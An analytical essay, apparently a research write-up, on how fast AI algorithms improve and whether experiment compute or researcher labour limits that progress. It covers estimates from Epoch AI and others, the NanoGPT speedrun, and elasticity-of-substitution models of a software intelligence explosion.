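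Small experiments led to the wrong answer about how to split compute between parameters and tokens. The Kaplan rule wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the problem was not visible in small models. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small model sizes and partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it using models of up to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than Gopher.

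Barnett's list also contains only methods that survived. When they were new, many other methods looked just as good in small tests. Wen and colleagues list ten optimisers whose inventors claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times, but fair tuning made many of these gains much smaller. Identifying the good methods took further experiments, often by other people. Barnett acknowledges that the estimates leave out this later validation and the failed attempts. The list is therefore good evidence that little compute is enough to invent methods, but much weaker evidence that it is enough to choose among them.

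Nobody knows how many changes look harmful in small runs but would help in large ones, because labs normally discard them. Forethought argues that more compute makes scale-dependent gains easier to notice, since a large advantage shows up even when researchers tune the new method badly. In the two-slope illustration, a test at 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, would give a multiplier of 2.0 and cost $23,000 to $45,000. A test at 10²⁰ FLOP would give a multiplier of 1.1 and cost about $115 to $225. A lab could run the larger test on 1,000 ideas for the price of one GPT-4-scale run. Cheaper compute may help most at this first stage of testing, where labs discard most of their ideas.

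## Did algorithms improve faster when labs could run more experiments?

Algorithms may have improved faster when labs could run more experiments, but the historical record can't show whether they did. Each year, developers have needed several times less compute to reach the same performance. Over the same years, labs also hired more researchers, bought more chips and trained bigger models, and any of these could explain the trend. The closest thing to a test is a public contest to train a small model quickly. A trial run costs a few dollars at most, and contestants have mostly been limited by a shortage of ideas.

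### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho and colleagues worked from the published results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on three standard collections of text. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(a × years since the start)

D_eff = D × exp(b × years since the start)

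N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and tokens that the methods of the starting year would have needed to reach the same loss. The rates of progress, a and b, are the values that best fit the data. If N_eff doubles every 24 months for a fixed N, and D_eff doubles every 12 months for a fixed D, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

The actual estimate was 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, but it is very uncertain. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

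The formula also treats all labs as equally good in any one year, which is false. Epoch AI reports a criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues also tried other versions of the formula, including some in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and these predicted unseen results almost as well. The data therefore can't clearly distinguish a steady flow of new methods from a few methods that become more valuable in bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the second.

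### What the current estimates count

In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that software progress runs at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This counts all training compute, including post-training. It is still the latest overall figure in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work up to September 2026.

Other estimates are higher or lower partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that each set a new low for the training compute used to reach a given level of capability. This measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can match existing models partly through distillation.

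The method is also sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

A low-end estimate of 1.6-fold a year comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. Contestants began with a design much like GPT-2's, so Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, treats their roughly 30-fold gain as seven years of progress, from 2019 to 2026.

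| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Pretraining of a small model on fixed data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | The same, plus better data and better use of it | 2.2-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.7-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Epoch AI | Recent years | All training, including data and post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
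| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with existing models, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold |

Researchers disagree about how much of this progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction does, but mostly from experience and without detailed evidence. Gundlach is more sceptical. A modern copy of the smallest GPT-2 needs about a tenth as many tokens as the original, but the original probably trained on the same text many times, which wastes compute. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount of data fixed, contributed only a factor of 2 to 4 over the period.

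Close agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time at between six and eight months: one from Ho and colleagues, Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year, and one based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Training compute and prices don't have to fall at the same speed, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

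Several-fold a year seems a safe estimate of overall algorithmic progress, but 10-fold may be too high as a long-run average. At that rate, algorithms would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Epoch AI estimates 2- to 5-fold a year from a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b.

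### Why a steady rate doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose that for several years training efficiency triples annually, while experiment compute quadruples and research staff grows by half. Three formulas then fit the record equally well:

efficiency ∝ (experiment compute)^0.79

efficiency ∝ (research staff)^2.7

efficiency ∝ 3^(years)

All three formulas give a tripling every year. In the third, the cause could be anything that builds up over time, such as a shared stock of published ideas. More years of the same pattern would not show which formula is right, because all three would still fit. That would require data from a year, lab or field in which the inputs changed separately.

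| What drives progress | If experiment compute only doubles in a year | At a lab with few chips but good researchers | In a contest where tests are nearly free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Efficiency grows 1.7-fold | It falls behind | Gains come faster as tests get cheaper |
| Researchers' own ideas | It still triples | It keeps up | Gains follow the hours people put in |
| Published ideas | It still triples | It keeps up by copying | Gains are fast until contestants have used the known ideas |
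| Larger training runs | It depends on the size of the largest run | It falls behind | Gains are slow, because the model stays small |

Several causes surely contributed, and the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 essay helps a little in separating them. Models improved that year without much growth in training compute, so larger runs can't have been the main cause. But OpenAI's research spending nearly doubled in 2025, so the main cause could have been extra experiments, or it could have been better data. AI agents have since become another input, and measured progress at Anthropic has sped up as they have taken on more of the work.

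### Did a shortage of near-frontier experiments slow progress?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that a lack of near-frontier experiments has not limited algorithmic progress. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress did not slow during this period, as it should have if such experiments were what limited it.

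Davidson gives no figures, but the first half of the argument is easy to check. The worldwide limit on the number of experiments at 1% of the largest run's size is:

number = world AI compute / (0.01 × compute of the largest run)

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, which is 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the number of possible near-frontier experiments falls by 42% a year, or 15-fold in five years. (Supply has grown faster than that in some years, so the actual fall was probably smaller.)

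If the rate of progress were proportional to that number, a 15-fold fall would cut annual growth from a tripling to about 8%. No recent estimate is close to that low. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that near-frontier experiments limit progress.

We can conclude much less about weaker versions of the claim, because nobody has measured progress precisely enough to detect a moderate slowdown. Ho and colleagues assume a constant rate of progress in their main formula. Newer estimates are higher, but they also count post-training. If old inventions become more valuable as training runs grow, measured efficiency can keep rising even while labs discover fewer new ones.

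A defender of near-frontier experiments can also reply that we should count experiments per lab rather than worldwide. A lab that spends $1 million on its final run and $5 million on tests can afford 500 tests at 1% of the final run's size. If it later spends a hundred times as much on both, it can still afford 500 tests at 1% of the new run's size. Individual labs may have kept running the same number of near-frontier tests while universities and smaller companies stopped running them.

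OpenAI's spending is consistent with this. In 2024, it spent about $4.5 billion outside final runs. A test at 1% of the scale of GPT-4.5's run would have cost $1.3 million to $12 million, so that money could have bought between 375 and 3,500 of them. If OpenAI's research budget for 2026 is $25 billion, and 1% of GPT-6 Astra's run costs $10 million to $20 million, the money left after the final run could buy between about 1,150 and 2,400 tests of that size. These are upper limits and the ranges are wide, but there is no sign of a collapse in the number of tests OpenAI could afford.

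OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending has grown three- to fourfold a year, which fits this too. Each dollar also buys more operations as chips improve, so the labs' computing power has grown about as fast as the largest runs. These spending figures cover only the period since 2023. Over ten years, the number of tests per lab may well have fallen, if the largest runs once took a much smaller share of a lab's chips.

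Whether the total number of experiments or the number at each lab matters more depends on how much labs share. When labs published their methods, one lab's experiment could save every other lab from running it. The leading American labs now keep most results to themselves, so each has to repeat much of the others' work, and the number of experiments it runs itself matters more. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for the years of open publication than for the present.

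Davidson could also reply that labs may not need near-frontier tests if they can extrapolate from smaller ones. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### Labs that were short of chips

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a lab that did well with few chips. Its R1 model came close to o1 within about four months, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI considers this less mysterious if software really improves several-fold a year.

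Even at 10-fold a year, four months of algorithmic progress would explain only a factor of about 2.2, leaving another factor of 4.6 unexplained. Distillation and an inefficient first attempt by OpenAI could each account for some of the rest.

DeepSeek is weak evidence about how many experiments a lab needs to lead, because it was following OpenAI. A better comparison would count the new compute multipliers that labs with many chips and labs with few each found independently. Labs don't publish enough about their failures and experiment budgets for anyone to do this.

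### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to isolating the effect of cheap tests. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants race to train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is at most 3.28. A copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached that loss in 45 minutes. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training text, and must submit enough runs to show that the result isn't luck.

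| Date | Record | Gain since the previous row | Cost of one timed run at $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – | $9–$18 |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 15-fold | $0.60–$1.20 |
| July 2025 | About 3 minutes | None | $0.60–$1.20 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 2.1-fold | $0.30–$0.60 |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 2.1-fold | $0.13–$0.27 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 6-fold | $0.02–$0.04 |

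(Preparing the software takes several untimed minutes, so a real test now costs more than the timed run.)

The contest's gains came fastest at the start, when tests were most expensive. If the price of tests had set the pace, gains should have come steadily faster as the price fell. Most of the early speed came from catching up with what the field already knew. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques gave 3.0-fold, and new inventions gave 1.6-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year over 22 months.

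The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Tests were no more expensive that spring than in the autumn, when records were falling again. The stall probably had more to do with how many people were trying and what ideas they had than with the chips available.

METR (2026) estimated that people had spent about 1,650 hours on the contest up to April 2026. Since early 2025, each 1% improvement had taken around 16 hours of work, and that figure hardly changed as the time for a full run fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The two leading contributors METR interviewed had better tools and intuitions by then, but the remaining ideas were harder to find, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out.

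Most of their hours went into ideas that failed. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, enough for thousands of full runs, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Two interviews and an AI model's guesses from the code are weak evidence for the exact number of hours, but better evidence that chips were a small part of the cost.

The steady pace ended in October 2026, when one idea, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. While the H100s train the model, the machine's otherwise idle CPUs build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that recur only a few times in the text, such as lines from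 *Moby-Dick*, the loss drops from around 4 to below 0.2.

At 16 hours per 1%, small improvements would have taken about 2,850 hours to match the gain from this single idea, more than METR's estimate for the whole contest up to April. The idea may help much less in a frontier model, which is trained on far more text and can store more of it without a table.

AI agents have tested the opposite case, with many runs and few new ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training updates instead of seconds. They used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 updates to 2,930. They were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but when the organisers required original ideas, none of their proposals beat the baseline. METR had a similar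 result when it gave agents up to $10,000 each. The best agents gained 1% to 1.5%, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts.

Part of this was waste, since METR thinks its set-up encouraged too many experiments. The quality of the researcher also matters a great deal. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 had cut training to 3,010 updates after 24 hours, while the older GPT-5.5 had cut it only to 3,234. Unless Fable also used many more chips, it did better because it chose better experiments.

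Cheap tests haven't guaranteed fast progress in other fields either. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of programs that solve linear programming problems, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Researchers can test these programs on ordinary computers, but better algorithms made them nine times faster between about 2001 and 2020, or 12% a year. Far less money and talent went into that field than into language models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

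Some speedrun discoveries carry over to large models. The contest produced the Muon optimiser when a test still cost around $10, and DeepSeek later used it for V4-Pro. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with a more than threefold speedup over the original on the small model. Jordan accepts that some of the other tricks are unlikely to scale.

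The contest is a poor guide to frontier labs in one respect, because contestants can test an idea at full scale within minutes. METR notes that a frontier lab may not know how valuable a new pretraining method is until it has spent millions of dollars on training. Speedrunners spent little on chips and still ran short of ideas, whereas OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on compute outside final training runs. OpenAI would be unlikely to spend that much if it could run tests as easily as the speedrunners can.

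## Can researchers and experiments replace each other?

Researchers and experiments can replace each other to some extent, but nobody has measured how far. A careful researcher can choose better experiments and need fewer of them, while a lab with spare chips can try many mediocre ideas instead of thinking hard about a few. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the output is the speed of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research labour and experiments.

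### A formula with no hard limit

The simplest candidate is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input has a fixed exponent:

speed of progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

All three quantities are multiples of today's level, so they start at 1. The exponents are Ryan Greenblatt's guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about how much one of Anthropic's models speeds up its staff. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. If a lab triples its experiment compute and changes nothing else, progress becomes 3^0.45, or about 1.6, times as fast. If its staff work four times as fast with the same chips, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

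Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers two other pairs somewhat plausible.

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Speed with 3 times the compute | Speed with 4 times the labour | Labour needed for 10 times the speed on today's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.64 | 2.14 | 66 times |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.39 | 2.64 | 27 times |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 2.16 | 1.52 | 2,150 times |

Labour here means the speed at which the existing staff do everything, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less than making the existing staff four times faster. Greenblatt also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, so two of the three figures in the last column are outside that range.

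Labs' spending gives a rough check on the exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab minimises its costs, the shares of its budget spent on labour and compute match the exponents. With the first pair, 1% more labour adds 0.55% to the speed and 1% more compute adds 0.45%, so such a lab would spend 55% of its research budget on labour and 45% on compute. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, which is closest to Greenblatt's third pair. But a lab that can't find enough good researchers will spend less on labour than the exponent implies, so the true labour exponent may well be higher than a third.

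### Where a ceiling comes from

Under Cobb-Douglas, a lab with enough labour could reach any speed on today's chips. That is hard to believe if ideas eventually need testing. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows for a limit:

speed of progress = [α × experiments^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α measures how much experiments matter at today's levels, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, which means ρ is negative, they are complements, and the scarce input holds back progress. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. At σ = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

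Suppose experiments stay at 1 while labour grows without limit. With ρ = −0.4, the term labour^−0.4 shrinks towards zero, which leaves only the experiments term:

ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, more or faster labour could raise the speed of progress to at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6, times today's. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, times.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
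|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling is also sensitive to α. At ρ = −0.4, it falls to 2.8 if experiments have two thirds of the weight and rises to 15.6 if they have one third.

If researchers and experiments have equal weights in the formula, the table also applies to a lab that gets more experiments without more staff. At ρ = −0.4, ten times as many experiments would make progress 2.4 times as fast, and unlimited experiments would make it less than six times as fast.

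### An argument from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this kind of formula to argue against a "software-only singularity", a runaway acceleration driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and experiments are complements, the acceleration lasts only until the lab runs short of compute. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that with a value that low, the acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

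In the Forethought essay, Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from. The closest reconstruction is the ceiling of about 6 at ρ = −0.4, but that ceiling limits the speed of progress, not the total amount. A lab progressing at five times today's speed would pass a tenfold improvement fairly soon, unless new ideas were also getting much harder to find.

Davidson also objects to the use of factory data, because such studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas the argument is about changes of a thousandfold or more. The objection is a good one. With twice the labour, the formulas in the table all give speeds between 1.33 and 1.41, although their ceilings range from 2 to infinity, so a formula can fit the observed range well and still be badly wrong about the ceiling.

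Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher than short-run ones. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab within days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since finding a better way to do research takes trial and error, and some of the trials are slow training runs. Davidson also gives an extreme example in which AI researchers work through an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This wouldn't get round a shortage of chips, because AI researchers run on chips themselves and would do the arithmetic far less efficiently than an ordinary program.

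Factory data don't show the effect of smarter workers, which probably matters more in research than on a production line. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee at a lab were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, a ceiling of 6 is much too low, because a lab could reach it just by having better people. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overrate the importance of talent.

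Partly for this reason, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. With abundant labour, a lab could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of code. It could also work on things that need few large runs, such as the software that surrounds a model. Only one such approach has to keep working for extra labour to remain useful. These arguments are sensible, but they don't establish a value for the ceiling or ρ. Stopping early is risky when two methods can swap rank near the end of training, and small runs miss some of the failures that appear in large ones.

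Epoch AI's other evidence is inconclusive. Among the software fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. That suggests compute is useful, but Epoch AI accepts that the comparison can't show whether compute and labour are complements. It also points out that decades of better programming tools haven't caused an explosion in research. This bears on how one research task limits another, and only indirectly on experiments.

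Labs' behaviour is another problem for low values of σ. If ρ is −0.4 and a lab's compute per researcher grows a thousandfold from a balanced starting point, another 10% of compute would speed up progress by only about 0.6%, so the lab should have little reason to buy more. Labs have instead bought chips as fast as they could. Either raw compute replaces labour more easily than machines do in factories, or raw compute is the wrong measure of research input.

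### An estimate from AI labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ directly from the choices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assumed that each lab buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. For a CES formula, that leads to a simple relation:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

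If compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, a lab with σ = 1 will use 10 times as much compute per employee, and its split of spending between compute and wages won't change. If σ is 2, it will use 100 times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0, compute per employee won't change.

The data cover 27 firm-years (one lab in one year) between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and include all staff, not just researchers. Wages for DeepMind, and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, came from financial statements. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They estimated the price of compute from the chips each lab had probably rented that year.

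With this relation they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes. They also tried a second version, in which the input is not compute but the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

experiments = x × research compute / compute of the largest training run

Here x allows for extrapolation from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is as good as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. In this version σ is estimated at −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

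The same history can give opposite answers. As a simplified example, suppose that over some years wages stay flat, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and both research compute per employee and the largest training run grow 100-fold.

| | Counting raw compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit, relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 10-fold, because each experiment is 100 times larger |
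| Units per employee | Rise 100-fold | Stay the same |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

If we count compute, labs responded to cheap compute by buying a lot of it, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. If we count experiments instead, they became much more expensive and labs still bought as many per employee, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways, and the gap between the two versions never closed.

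| Variation | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the fifth row is an exception. Its σ of 0.89 makes raw compute a weak complement to labour, so the evidence that the two are substitutes depends on how one calculates the price of a chip.

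### The ratio behind the estimate

Labs don't publish their research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it as a third of the compute of each lab's known models. They based this on a report in *The Information* that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

Later evidence shows that the ratio of one third that Whitfill and Wu assumed is far too low. The known models are the ones that labs released, so the relevant comparison is with final training runs. OpenAI spent about 9 times as much on other research compute as on final runs, Z.ai about 7 times and MiniMax about 3 times, based on Denain and Wu's figures. Some of that other compute went to synthetic data and unreleased models, and experiments use chips less efficiently, but these factors are unlikely to account for a 10- to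 28-fold difference. Much of the money that OpenAI classed as training probably paid for experiments.

An error in the level of the ratio doesn't change the estimate of σ. If true research compute was always 28 times the assumed amount, the extra factor goes into the constant. Differences between labs don't matter either, because Whitfill and Wu gave each lab its own constant. The estimates go wrong only if the ratio changed over time, and Denain and Wu have just one year of data for each company, which isn't enough to show whether it did.

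Suppose that in the example above the ratio of research compute to the largest run fell tenfold because labs moved their chips from many small projects to a few huge ones. Research compute per employee then grew only 10-fold. If we measure compute, it became 10 times cheaper and its use per employee grew 10-fold, so σ is 1. If we measure experiments, they became 10 times more expensive and their number per employee fell to a tenth, so σ is again 1. The contradiction disappears, and both measures point to Cobb-Douglas. Nobody knows whether the ratio fell that much, but such a change over a decade is plausible.

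The second estimate is more fragile than the first. A constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this result "could be badly wrong". Their equation for it also has training compute on both sides, once as the basis for research compute and once as a separate variable. The two cancel out, so the estimate of σ contains no independent information about experiments and depends only on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices when training compute is held constant.

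For the same reason, one argument for the second version is weak. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right thing to count, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ a lot. However, because research compute is defined as a third of training compute, adding training compute could change σ even if the first version were correct.

### What later work does with σ

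Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called these findings "inconclusive" in September 2026. They suggest that labs could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to vary only the amount of AI labour, and the cheapest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

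The survey would help to settle the weight α, but probably not the elasticity of substitution σ. Doubling labour multiplies speed by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and by 1.38 at ρ = −0.4, and no manager can judge a difference that small. Even with ten times the labour, the multiples are only 3.2 and 2.4, so an experiment to estimate σ would need large differences between teams and a good measure of how much each team had achieved. An experiment could more easily rule out perfect complements, where doubling one input adds nothing.

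In the meantime, modellers choose a value. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken mostly from models of the wider economy. This σ describes how well one research task can replace another. The compute in the model is used to run AI researchers, and Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. It would therefore be a misuse of 0.61 to put it into the ceiling formula, where it would give a maximum speed of about 3.

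### Counting the cheap runs

The number of GPT-4-scale runs that a lab can afford is rising quickly. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and each dollar buys more operations every year. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's chips could do roughly 40 of these runs a month. If the share of compute used for research stays the same, that number would rise to at least 120 within about a year.

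The number of experiments that each use a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute may not rise. Worldwide it has probably fallen, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. At a leading lab, the number stays level if the lab's supply of chips grows only as fast as its largest run.

The two ways of counting lead to very different estimates of how much cheap training runs should have sped up progress. OpenAI's original cluster needed three months to train GPT-4. In that time, Colossus 2 could do about 140 runs of that size, or about three the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The table shows how much faster progress would be on Colossus 2 than on the original cluster if both ran only experiments, with the same researchers and equally difficult problems. The middle row is a compromise in which the size needed for a useful experiment grows with the square root of the size of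 the largest run.

| Size of a useful experiment | Growth in the number | Speed under Cobb-Douglas (compute exponent 0.45) | Speed under CES (ρ = −0.4, equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-4's | 140-fold | 9.2 times | 4.1 times |
| Grows with the square root of the largest run | 21-fold | 3.9 times | 3.0 times |
| A fixed share of the largest run | 3-fold | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

In the bottom row, the choice of formula makes no difference. Even in the top row, it matters less than the choice of what to count. (The first two rows go far beyond, or close to, the 30-fold limit of Greenblatt's formula, so they are only rough.)

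Davidson would also count experiments that reach a fixed level of capability, which gives a more generous total. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models as good as GPT-4 on the same chips. If efficiency and compute both tripled in a year, it could train nine times as many. But better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because the largest run uses them too, and the lab still has to test at a fixed share of that run's operations.

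How much cheap GPT-4-scale runs help a lab depends on the problems it is studying, so no single way of counting experiments suits every kind of research. Such a run is still as good a test as ever of whether a new optimiser beats a well-tuned old one at that size, but it becomes a worse test of whether a model a hundred times larger will train without sudden failures. Labs may face more problems of the second kind as their final runs grow.

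Researchers can also make smaller experiments useful. Whitfill and Wu treat the extrapolation factor x as constant, but better scaling laws and better-designed tests would raise it. If a lab could learn as much from a test at 0.1% of the largest run's compute as it used to learn from one at 1%, it could run ten times as many tests on the same chips. Marin's loss forecast, which needed 1/300 of the final run's compute, is a step in that direction. But forecasting the loss of a whole recipe is easier than deciding whether one small change will still help at full size.

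## Do cheaper experiments make progress compound?

Cheaper experiments probably speed up algorithmic progress, but they are unlikely to make it compound by themselves. Progress compounds if each improvement speeds up later ones enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A better algorithm can speed up later improvements by letting a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers on the same chips. On most estimates, the extra experiments alone are not enough to make progress compound. The two effects together might be enough, but estimates differ on whether they are.

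### Ideas get harder to find

A lab can discover each idea only once, and it tends to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between parameters and training tokens as examples of gains that labs have already used up.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an example to show how this affects a feedback loop. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, efficiency would mathematically become infinite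 after 8 months, though in reality it would reach physical limits first. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

Most growth models of AI research use a formula that goes back to the economist Chad Jones. With experiments and labour as separate inputs, it is:

dA/dt = A^φ × (E^γ × L^(1−γ))^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, E is the number of useful experiments a lab can do in a given time, and L is research labour. The exponent γ is the weight of experiments relative to labour, and Greenblatt guessed that it is 0.45. λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. At φ = 1, the same research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. Below 1, that percentage shrinks as efficiency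 rises.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the formula reduces to:

growth of A = r × [γ × growth of E + (1 − γ) × growth of L], where r = λ / (1 − φ)

The growth rates are logarithmic, so tripling in a year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. An r above 1 causes runaway progress only if the improvements feed back into research. For example, Forethought estimates that r is about 5 for graphics chips, which have improved quickly but not explosively.

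### More tests on the same chips

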